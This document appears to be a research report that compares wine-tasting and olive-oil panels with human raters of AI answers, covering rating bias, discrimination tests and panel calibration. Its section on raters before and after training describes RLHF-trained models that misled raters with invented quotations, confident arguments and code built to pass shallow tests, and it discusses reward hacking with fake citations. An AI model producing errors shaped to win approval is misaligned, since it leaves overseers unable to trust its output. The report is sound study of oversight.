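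The dye may not have been perfectly neutral. Morrot and colleagues tested it with 300 triangle tests in opaque glasses under red light. Tasters picked the odd glass 120 times, when guessing would give 100. The researchers reported no significant difference, but guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers only about one time in a hundred. We would expect this score if tasters detected the dye in one trial out of ten and guessed in the rest. That is too rare to explain the main result, especially since there is no reason for a faint smell of dye to resemble cherries.

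In a later experiment, *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022) avoided the forced choice by asking people to rate the strength of each odor. They also served the wines in black glasses that hid their color. Red-wine odors again seemed stronger in the dyed white wine than in the undyed one. The ratings from the black glasses showed that the white wine did have some of those odors, though more weakly than a red. Twistel and colleagues suggest that a red color directs attention to them. If so, the tasters noticed a faint smell of cherry that they would otherwise have missed, rather than imagining it.

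Unlike price, color is part of the wine, and it is normally a good clue. Morrot and colleagues estimate that people who smell a wine without seeing it correctly identify it as red or white about 70 percent of the time, so sight is far more reliable than smell for telling the two apart. The students went wrong because the experimenters had separated the color from everything that usually comes with it.

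### The same text by a person or a machine

For AI outputs, the closest equivalent to a label of origin is a statement of who wrote the text. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing produced by ChatGPT. People gave lower ratings when they believed an AI model had written a piece or helped write it than when they believed a person had written it alone. Ratings seemed to fall largely because the writing felt less authentic. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, the average drop was 6.2 percent, which would lower a 5 on a seven-point scale to about 4.7.

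Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used a comparison in place of a rating. Their material came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took thirty of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of those styles. Then 556 people each saw five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors, one saw the true authors, and one saw them swapped:

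| Labels shown | GPT-4's version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The last two rows differ by 13.7 points, which is the preference for whichever passage carried the human label. This difference comes from moving the human label from one passage to the other, so it is about twice the effect of labeling a pair that had no labels before. In the Bradley–Terry model, the human label creates a reward gap of about 0.28, enough to win 57 percent of comparisons between equally good passages. The reward gap from coming first in the two-glass wine test was three times as large.

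It is unclear how much of this is a preference for people over machines, because the human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, and readers may have deferred to his fame. With the same labels, AI judges preferred the human label by 34.3 points, two and a half times the figure for human readers. Haverals and Martin also tried the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on AI judges, whose preference for the human label was about as strong. A developer who uses AI models as judges therefore has at least as much reason to hide the author as one who hires people.

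Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of the label. They had the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, presented under a human author's name, the AI model's name or no name, and rated its creativity, originality and appeal on seven-point scales. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

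The result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. The story scored 4 percent lower with the AI label than with the human one, which is close to the average in the 16 experiments. But only 160 of the 254 people in the analysis saw one of those two labels, so the true difference could be anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2. Reliably detecting a 6 percent penalty would take roughly 370 people per label, and Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their study was too small to detect small effects. The low score without any label is harder to reconcile with an AI penalty, because readers who aren't told otherwise would presumably assume a human author, but chance could explain that too.

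Some differences between the studies may still be real. A reader who sees one story with one name above it has little reason to think about authorship. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people and excluded from their analysis the 43 who could not correctly recall the author line afterward. Seeing "Queneau" beside "GPT-4" makes the contrast very likely to be noticed. A slight preference that would barely change a rating can also decide a choice between two passages of similar quality.

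Labels also affect some readers more than others. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story if it carried the human label, while people with a high opinion showed no such difference. The size of the penalty for the AI label therefore depends on who is in the group. People who rate AI answers for a living may have a better or worse opinion of AI than the public does.

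The label had a much larger effect on how long readers thought the story took to write. They guessed about two and a half hours for a human author and six minutes for the AI model. In all groups, people who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more. That doesn't prove that apparent effort causes enjoyment, since people who like a story may assume it took longer to write. If apparent effort does increase enjoyment, raters might give a long, elaborate answer credit for looking like hard work even when they know a machine produced it in seconds.

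### Two descriptions of one model

In most of the comparisons used for RLHF, AI models wrote both answers, so a penalty on AI authorship would cancel out, but a belief that one model is better than the other would not. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) is the closest experiment to putting a price tag on a model. In it, 365 people in Britain chose between two chatbots and then used the one they had picked. One chatbot was rated five stars for performance and the other three. About half of the participants also saw an energy label, which graded the five-star model F and the three-star model B.

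Both chatbots were the same model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who saw the energy label, 105 chose the high-performance version and 68 the efficient one. Those who chose the high-performance version gave it a median quality rating of 5.33, compared with 5.00 from those who chose the efficient one, and were also more satisfied. If ties count as half, a randomly chosen person from the high-performance group would give a higher quality rating than one from the efficient group about 63 percent of the time.

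Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, and it may be one, but their participants chose their own version, whereas in the wine experiments the researchers decided which price each person saw. People who picked five stars over energy efficiency may already have been more enthusiastic about AI and would then have rated any chatbot higher. To reduce this problem, Klesel and Messer excluded the people who saw no energy label, but the remaining participants still chose freely, which sorts them by attitude.

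Their design offers a partial remedy because the energy label was shown to a random group of participants, and it raised the share choosing the efficient version from 4.7 to 39.3 percent. If a three-star description really makes a chatbot seem worse, average quality ratings should be lower among everyone who saw the label than among everyone who didn't. This comparison would avoid self-selection, but it would show only about a third of the effect, since only about a third of the people changed their choice. It would also include any direct effect of the energy label on the ratings. Assigning the star ratings at random would be simpler.

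### What blinding leaves in place

Hiding price and authorship from the judge can prevent all the effects described so far. A competition can pour from covered bottles, and a developer can remove the models' names. This takes little effort and works whatever the direction of the bias. But an experienced rater may still recognize a model from its phrasing, much as a taster may guess the producer of a familiar wine.

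Blinding can't hide features of the output itself, such as length, layout and tone, because raters have to read an answer to judge it. When Haverals and Martin hid who wrote each passage, people still chose GPT-4's passages slightly more often than Queneau's, so something in the writing itself attracted them.

Arena's votes are evidence of how such features affect people who don't know which model they are reading. Since 2024 its operators have published rankings that adjust for style. They add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the difference in style between the two answers:

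$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma (s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here *s* measures a feature such as length, and *γ*, which the operators estimate from the votes, is how much one unit of that feature adds to an answer's apparent reward. Longer answers won more often than the models' overall strength would predict, and length had a larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. If *γ* for length were 0.25, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56 percent of the time. A human label gave about the same advantage in the Queneau experiment. Training on such votes could amplify the advantage of longer answers.

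The adjustment doesn't show whether voters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. Some answers are longer because they include a necessary warning or a worked example, and a ranking that subtracts the whole effect of length removes credit those answers deserve.

People do not favor padding in every setting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, superficial features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices. That figure is an average over several features, so people may like some of them and dislike others. The raters may also have read more carefully than Arena's voters, who are volunteers and can vote after a glance. Appearance is likely to affect choices most when close reading takes effort.

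A confident tone is a harder problem than length. Among people, confidence is often a fair clue to knowledge, and a rater who can't check a claim about tax law may have no better one. The Bordeaux students similarly relied on a wine's color, which is normally a useful clue, but an experimenter had dyed the wine. With an AI model, training itself can make confidence misleading, because changing "this may be the cause" to "this is the cause" takes no additional knowledge and may raise the score. All the raters see the same sentence, so they share the bias, and a larger panel won't remove it.

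Sensory laboratories serve wine in black glasses when they don't want its color to mislead tasters. Similarly, a developer can show raters both answers as plain text, or compare only answers of about the same length. But removing formatting can hide a real merit, since numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. Tone is even harder to remove, because an editor who makes every answer equally cautious also hides the difference between a model that hedges when it is likely to be wrong and one that doesn't.

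A developer can at least test how easily a panel is swayed. Rewriting an answer to make the same claims at greater length or with more assurance is the textual equivalent of dyeing the wine. The developer can then give raters both versions as an ordinary pair. Raters asked only which answer is more accurate should choose each version about half the time. If they choose the more assured version 65 percent of the time, its tone accounts for a reward gap of about 0.6, and training will push the model toward sounding more assured.

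## Judgments checked against a known answer

Repeat tests put only an upper limit on validity, and judges who share a bias can agree on a mistake. Measuring validity requires comparing the judgments with a right answer that doesn't come from the judges. Some experimenters prepare the samples themselves, so they know which glass holds the different wine or which line of a program contains a fault. Others have people work out the answer in advance, with no time limit.

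### Picking the odd glass out

In a triangle test, the taster tries to pick the odd sample out of three, and the tester knows which one it is. *Triangle*, a guide from the Australian Wine Research Institute, lists the six possible serving orders: AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB. FAO's *Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test* describes a manufacturer who tests a changed recipe with 12 assessors, two for each order. Eight pick the odd sample. If all 12 were guessing, eight or more would be right only about 2 percent of the time, so the manufacturer concludes that the two recipes taste different.

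With 30 tasters, guessing gives 10 correct answers on average. According to the table in FAO's *Triangle Test for Difference*, at least 15 must be correct for a significant result at the 5 percent level. The threshold is 15 because guessers would get 15 or more correct about 4 percent of the time, but 14 or more about 9 percent of the time.

Half the tasters being right does not mean that half could tell the difference, because some guessed correctly. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the usual correction. If a share *d* of tasters can tell the wines apart and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is

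$$c = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{c - 1/3}{2/3} = \frac{0.50 - 0.33}{0.67} = 0.25$$

About a quarter of the tasters, seven or eight people, recognized the odd glass. The other 22 or 23 guessed, and a third of them guessed correctly. This estimate is rough because with only 30 tasters, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about half. A negative result would also be weak evidence, because even if a quarter of all tasters can tell the wines apart, a panel of 30 will give fewer than 15 correct answers about 43 percent of the time.

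Christensen considers it unrealistic to divide people into those who always detect a difference and those who always guess. The alternative is Thurstone's model, in which every taster's impressions vary, and a panel that gets half its triangles right is tasting two wines whose typical impressions lie about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Suppose the wines differ only in sweetness, and the same tasters get one glass of each and must pick the sweeter. They would be right about 85 percent of the time, because it is much easier to find a difference when you know what kind to look for. The same correction for guessing would then suggest that 70 percent of them could tell the difference, rather than 25 percent, although neither the wines nor the tasters have changed.

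### What tasters can identify

Muriel Bristol, who studied algae, told the statistician Ronald Fisher that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher tested her blind with eight cups in random order, four of each kind. Bristol reportedly sorted all eight correctly, which someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of doing.

Naming a wine is harder than finding the odd one out, because the taster has to compare it with remembered wines. Still, in most years a few candidates pass the Master Sommelier tasting exam, which gives them 25 minutes to describe six unlabeled wines and name their grapes, origins and vintages. By contrast, Morrot and colleagues estimated 70 percent accuracy for telling red wine from white by smell alone, when guessing would give 50 percent. Identifying a wine is also a different skill from judging its quality.

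By contrast, tasters in experiments by Masset and Raub and by Mantonakis and colleagues compared glasses of one wine as if they held different wines. These failures don't prove that the tasters would have failed a triangle test. People taking a triangle test know that two glasses match and look for the pair, but nobody had asked these tasters to look for duplicates. Their impressions of the same wine also varied from glass to glass, as Hodgson's judges' scores did, so five identical glasses may have seemed like five slightly different wines. Most people who rate AI outputs are in a similar position to these tasters, because they have to say which answer is better and nobody tells them whether there is a mistake or what kind it might be.

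### Raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of how training a model on human approval affects raters' accuracy. People checked a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on questions where the correct answer was known.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had established which answer was correct. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to judge the model's answer. In the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a given problem, and could run it on their own inputs. A full set of tests,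 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program actually worked. Raters did not know whether the model they were checking had been through RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on earlier human judgments of such arguments and once with one based on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

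| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. With the first reward model, the raters did worse than chance. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rise there cannot come from a change in the questions, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

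The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness alone does not explain the result. Error rates rose for most raters, including 71 and 76 percent of those in the two reading experiments and nine of the ten programmers, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

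The outputs show how the raters were misled. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted raters to a problem. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test, although it passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

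The programming task also provided measures of both consensus and validity, which is rare. Two raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but a rater's verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were all that the raters' verdicts had in common, their correlation with correctness would be about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. The observed correlation accounts for only 0.24 (0.49 squared) of the 0.63. This suggests that more than half of what the raters agreed on was something other than correctness, though the calculation is rough because a program was either right or wrong and the raters answered on a five-step scale. Performance on the easy tests is a likely source of the remaining agreement, because passing them correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59.

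### Objections to the experiment

Most people need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words. The raters had three, so they could only search for the relevant lines. More time would surely have reduced their errors. It might not have reduced the difference between the two models, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time to find out. They did not vary the raters' skill either. They dropped a quarter of the people they hired for the reading task and half of those hired for the programming task, for low accuracy, cheating or carelessness, and they paid more for correct verdicts, so the remaining raters were probably more careful than ordinary ones. With only ten programmers, though, the increase in their individual error rates is barely significant (p = 0.049).

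The training has drawn more serious criticism. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code, first in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and then in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the software had cut each passage to about a tenth of its length before the model received it. For 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified a correct answer, so the training could reward only persuasive arguments.

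Chandna and colleagues then reran the training that used Arena votes with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance. They say that even then there was no "reward hacking" (exploiting flaws in the reward), because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. That definition is narrow, because a model that earns more reward while still guessing may well have learned to argue better, as Wen and colleagues reported.

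Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The first point is weak, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The second is better, because raters often lack the information they need to verify an answer, and a reward model trained on their choices can't learn to verify it either.

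The dispute is therefore about how often training has this effect, and the finding that raters approved more of the wrong answers still stands. Training can make errors more convincing to real people when the reward does not depend on the truth, but it can also make the model more accurate if the truth is within reach and earns reward. In another experiment that supports this, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less.

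The evidence from the programs is less compromised. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human half of the experiment, with or without the corrections. The models were also small, from 2023 and 2024, and far weaker than current systems. The closest later work is about invented references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced only by checking, and that developers usually skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

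### Faults planted in code

Other experiments test whether people can find a known error in a model's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew Python supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. Each person completed six short tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

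They readily noticed the obvious faults but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones:

| Program | Silent fault | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Lists who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Reports each machine's current status | Uses the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
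| Orders a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 |
| Removes duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Adds up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant. In four more, the participant recognized the fault but failed to fix it.

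People who missed a silent fault were usually sure of themselves. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor could not have used their confidence to decide which programs needed a second look. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. But part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a fault after finding it.

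The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent faults, compared with 17 percent for the six beginners. The overall rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had learned how their first three programs had done. In the second round they aimed their checks better but did not check more often. The order of the programs may also have mattered. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is a hint at most.

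A test of reviewers should count false alarms as well as faults caught, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports both. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result lacks some required property. AI models wrote the assertions, half of which were wrong, and 86 programmers judged ten each. They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and rejected 49 percent of the wrong ones, and their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

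These programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from wrong ones, since they rejected 49 percent of the wrong ones and 26 percent of the correct ones. But review at this level achieves little when errors are uncommon. If one assertion in ten is wrong, about 7 percent of the assertions they approve will still be wrong, and they will have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

The programmers' experience did not predict their accuracy, unlike in the study of the coding agent. That study had few advanced programmers, so its result may be due to chance, but its participants also had longer to work and could run the code, which gives skill more opportunity to affect accuracy. AI-written explanations did not help either. When an explanation left out one of an assertion's conditions, the programmers were less accurate than with no explanation (54 percent versus 63 percent) but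 more confident.

The form of an error strongly affected how hard it was to see. One program returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion for this program mishandled repeats, and only 10 percent of programmers noticed. For another program, the wrong assertion left out a requirement that the inputs be whole numbers, and 75 percent rejected it, while 82 percent accepted the correct one. Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud, and found that people did well when they could check the assertion against the requirements one by one. They had a specific comparison to make, as tasters do when asked which of two glasses is sweeter.

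### Which errors survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval leaves mainly the mistakes reviewers miss. This argument depends on human judgment being systematically wrong on some tasks. Training on that judgment rewards any error that looks right to the judges. If similar people then review the output, they will miss the same errors, so work that has passed review can still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors, and that many of the errors current models make are fairly easy to catch.

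The experiments support the premise that people miss errors systematically. In the coding-agent study, the share of people who missed a fault ranged from hardly anyone to nearly everyone, depending on the fault. Suppose ten programmers like those participants review each program separately, and each finds a given fault with the probability in the table. On average, about 8 percent of the faults would get past all ten, compared with fewer than 1 percent if the six faults had been equally easy to find. More than four-fifths of these missed faults would be the merging of back-to-back classes, which all ten would miss about 42 percent of the time. Only 12 people worked on each fault, so the exact figures are uncertain, but review clearly filters out the easy faults and leaves the hard ones, even without any training.

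Almost all the evidence that training makes this worse comes from Wen and colleagues. The filtering of easy faults does not fully explain their result, because the model's wrong answers to the same questions became more persuasive. The corrected rerun by Chandna and colleagues is a reason to doubt that this happens in every training run. But it does not refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose claim is about the errors that remain, not how many there are. In the rerun, 28 percent of the answers were still wrong after training, and nobody showed those answers to raters, so the model may have become more accurate while its remaining errors became harder to spot.

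Whether an error gets past reviewers depends on their time and tools as well as their understanding. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study still did not approve about half of the trained model's wrong programs. They missed errors that a person with ten minutes and a few simple tests tends to miss, but the full set of tests exposed those errors. Similarly, a single example with a charge and an equal refund was enough to reveal the fault in the billing program.

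Bowkis and colleagues give two further reasons for concern that these experiments barely address. First, AI agents may make mistakes that people don't make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The faults in the coding-agent study were ordinary human slips, such as writing "less than or equal to" for "less than". Second, an agent's argument may rest on concepts that no reviewer can follow, in which case extra time would not help.

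All the tasks in these experiments also had a definite right answer, which made it possible to count the errors. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about questions without one, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe to release. As a substitute, they propose using tasks that a specialist can judge easily but other people cannot, and treating the specialist's verdict as the known answer. Another option is to use finished research that the AI model has not seen, where later work has settled who was right.

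## Panels trained and tested as measuring instruments

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), an international standard on choosing and training tasters, calls a panel a true "measuring instrument". Sensory scientists try to train and retest tasters much as a laboratory adjusts a thermometer against known temperatures and checks it again later.

ISO uses "expert" in two senses. An expert in the general sense has enough knowledge or experience to give a competent opinion. An expert sensory assessor has demonstrably sharp senses and long training in sensory tests, and gives consistent, repeatable results. A winemaker with thirty years in the trade, or a doctor whom an AI company hires to rate medical answers, is an expert in the general sense but may never have been tested for repeatability.

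### Building a panel

The first step is screening, for which ISO lists tests of color vision, taste, smell, texture and hearing, and of the ability to describe sensations in words. In *Chemical and Sensory Characterization of Cabernet Sauvignon Wines*, a study of Chinese red wines, Tang, Xi and colleagues (2019) screened 40 people who regularly took part in tastings and kept the 12 who did best.

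The panel then agrees on a vocabulary, and the leader gives each word a physical reference so that everyone uses it for the same sensation. In *Comparative assessment of Riesling wine fault development by the electronic tongue*, Potter, Warren and colleagues (2024) gave their panel 25 grams of bedding that had been in contact with mice as the reference for "mousy", a fault that bacteria cause in wine.

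References also fix points on the scale. In the same study, a low vegetal smell was defined as 5 ml of canned green bean juice in 30 ml of plain white wine, and a high one as 42 ml. Mihnea, Aleixandre-Tudó and colleagues (2018), in *Basic In-Mouth Attribute Evaluation*, trained 13 people with little experience of wine in 15 one-hour sessions. They tasted fructose at 1, 4, 6 and 8 grams per liter for sweetness, and three strengths of quinine for bitterness. Once they could recognize and rank the solutions, they rated a red wine spiked with the same substances on a line from 0 to 100 and discussed their scores until they agreed. They had so much trouble with astringency, the dry, puckering feeling that tannins cause, that they spent four more sessions on it.

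Panelists get feedback as they practice. Potter and colleagues included blind replicates in each training session. Afterward, the panelists compared their own averages with the panel's, and anyone more than two standard deviations away went back to the reference sample and tried again.

The amount of training varies widely. Potter and colleagues trained their panel for two hours and called it semitrained, while Tang and colleagues trained theirs for 90 hours. In *Temporal Check-All-That-Apply (TCATA) Reveals Matrix Interaction Effects on Flavor Perception*, Poveromo and Hopfer (2019) spent four and a half hours teaching 12 people to record flavors as they came and went during a sip. In one exercise, the panelists practiced on music instead of wine, marking when they could hear the piano, the guitar and the backing vocals in Queen's "Somebody to Love."

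### Testing the instrument

A companion standard, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), explains how to measure a panel's performance. It covers discrimination (whether scores distinguish products that differ), repeatability (which this report calls reliability) and agreement between assessors (consensus). The panel leader can run a special test, the preferred method for certifying assessors, or analyze scores from routine work. The results show who needs retraining and who should leave the panel.

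A panel leader needs all three measures. An assessor who scores every drink 50 out of 100 is perfectly repeatable but doesn't distinguish between the drinks. If an assessor discriminates and repeats well but scores every drink 20 points higher than everyone else, the leader can subtract the 20 points. An assessor whose scores rise and fall at random needs more practice or should be replaced.

Poveromo and Hopfer declared their panel trained once its ratings of blind duplicates showed no significant differences. That criterion is weak on its own, because a very noisy panel would also meet it, so they also required panelists to identify the reference samples correctly. In the main tasting, all 12 panelists scored between 0.75 and 0.88 on a repeatability index that runs from 0 to 1. There is no figure from before the training, so the index can't be used to measure how much the panel improved.

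One of those 12 panelists scored consistently across repeats but agreed poorly with the rest, at 0.16 to 0.60 on a similar index, while the panel's median values were at least 0.71. Poveromo and Hopfer kept this panelist's data. It was impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the panelist was mistaken or had noticed something the others missed.

ISO defines an assessor's bias as a tendency to score above or below the true value, or the panel mean if the true value is unknown. The panel mean includes any bias the assessors share, so calibrating against it can't correct that bias. Fracassetti, Camoni and colleagues (2020), in *Chemical Characterization and Volatile Profile of Trebbiano di Lugana Wine*, calibrated nine expert judges on a young wine and used the panel's median scores as the reference. If most of the nine overrated the wine's acidity, the calibration taught the others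 to overrate it too.

Feedback can also discourage the only panelist who is right. Suppose 12 of 13 panelists can't smell a fault and rate it 0, while the thirteenth rates it 2 on a 0-to-3 scale. That rating is 3.3 standard deviations above the panel mean, so under the rule in the Riesling study the thirteenth panelist would have to practice and try again. The physical reference limits the damage, because the panelist can smell the mouse bedding again and become more certain. Without a reference, the easiest way to satisfy the panel leader is to stop reporting the smell.

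A panel's standards can also change over time. ISO calls this panel drift and defines it as a change in ratings of a constant reference product. Checking whether panelists agree with each other will not reveal drift if they all drift together. The ISO standard does not cover comparisons between panels, which matter most when a grade has legal consequences.

### Olive oil, where the panel's verdict is law

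In the European Union, a bottler may call an olive oil "extra virgin" only if it passes chemical tests and would also satisfy a tasting panel. The International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body, developed the tasting method.

A panel has 8 to 12 trained tasters. Each works alone, with warm oil in a dark glass that hides its color. The tasters mark the strength of each defect on a 10-centimeter line. The main defects are fusty (from olives that fermented in a heap), musty, winey, rancid, and a wet-wood flavor from frostbitten olives. They also mark the oil's merits, fruitiness, bitterness and pungency, but aren't asked to rate its overall quality.

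The panel leader finds the median score for every attribute, and the defect with the highest median decides the grade. An extra virgin oil has a defect median of 0 and a fruitiness median above 0. A virgin oil also has some fruitiness, but its defect median can be as high as 3.5. Oil that fails both standards is called lampante and must be refined before it can be sold as food.

Here are invented scores from eight tasters:

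| Attribute | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancid | 2.4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Fusty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruity | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

This oil is virgin, because its worst defect has a median of 2.3. Taster B missed the rancidity completely, but the median would be the same if B had marked 2.0. B's zero would have lowered a mean.

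The leader must also check the spread of the scores that decide the grade. If *IQR* is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the scores, and *N* is the number of tasters, the robust coefficient of variation is

$$CV_r = \frac{1.25 \times IQR}{1.35 \times \sqrt{N}} \times \frac{100}{\text{median}}$$

For rancidity, the middle half of the scores runs from 1.9 to 2.7, so *IQR* is 0.8 and the coefficient is about 11 percent. A panel's grade is not valid if the coefficient exceeds 20 percent.

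The boundary between virgin and extra virgin works much like a vote. With eight tasters, the median for a defect rises above 0 as soon as four of them report it. Suppose an oil is so faintly rancid that each taster has a 50 percent chance of noticing. A panel will deny it the extra virgin grade 64 percent of the time, and two equally good panels will give it different grades 46 percent of the time. If each taster has an 80 percent chance of noticing, two panels will disagree only about 2 percent of the time.

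This helps explain a long dispute in Spain, where bottlers complain that one approved panel can pass an oil that another fails. They want chemical measurements to play a larger part. Defenders of the test reply that no such measurement yet finds every defect that people can taste. Both can be right, since competent panels will keep disagreeing about oils near the boundary between passing and failing.

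EU law allows for such disagreement by letting the owner appeal when an official panel rejects the grade on the label. Two more panels then taste the oil, at least one of them approved by the country that produced it, and the owner wins only if both confirm the label. Suppose each taster has a 20 percent chance of reporting a particular defect in an oil that is free of it. One panel would wrongly reject the oil about 6 percent of the time, but an appeal would lower the chance of losing the grade to 0.6 percent. For the faintly rancid oil, an appeal lowers that chance only from 64 to 55 percent.

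These calculations assume that a panel's members make mistakes independently. If their training has made them overly sensitive to mustiness, they will tend to err together. The Council therefore sends the same samples to many panels and uses the results to decide which panels to recognize. This can catch a panel that has drifted from the others, but not a drift they all share.

The method makes different panels use the same few words in the same way. It doesn't predict how much a buyer will enjoy the oil, since bitterness and pungency count as merits and many people dislike both.

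### How much the training achieves

Mihnea and colleagues compared their 13 trained novices with 10 winemakers who had attended a single one-hour briefing. Both panels rated the same 12 South African red wines, served in black glasses and in balanced orders.

On an index where 1 is perfect, agreement about astringency was 0.73 among the novices and 0.80 among the winemakers. The difference in performance was not statistically significant. Agreement between the two panels was 0.61. After fifteen hours of training, the novices therefore seem to have performed about as well as the winemakers on this difficult attribute. It is less clear how much of this was due to the training, because no untrained novices rated the wines.

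Agreement between the panels was close to zero for sweetness, sourness, bitterness and the burning sensation of alcohol, although both panels had tasted reference solutions and used the same scale. This was probably mostly because the wines were so similar on these attributes. Mihnea and colleagues had chosen them for their tannins, which varied ninefold, but on the other attributes the weakest and strongest wines were seldom more than two points apart on a ten-point scale. Even calibrated panels agree less when the samples are alike.

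Training also can't make people notice what their senses can't detect. Potter and colleagues added spoilage yeast or bacteria to bottles of Riesling and tested them weekly. An electronic tongue, a set of seven chemical sensors, distinguished the treated wines from untreated wine after 7 days. The panel's ratings first showed significant differences on day 35. The sensors respond to any chemical change, pleasant or not, so the wine may still have been good to drink on day 7. But a winemaker who relied on the panel would have had four weeks less to save it.

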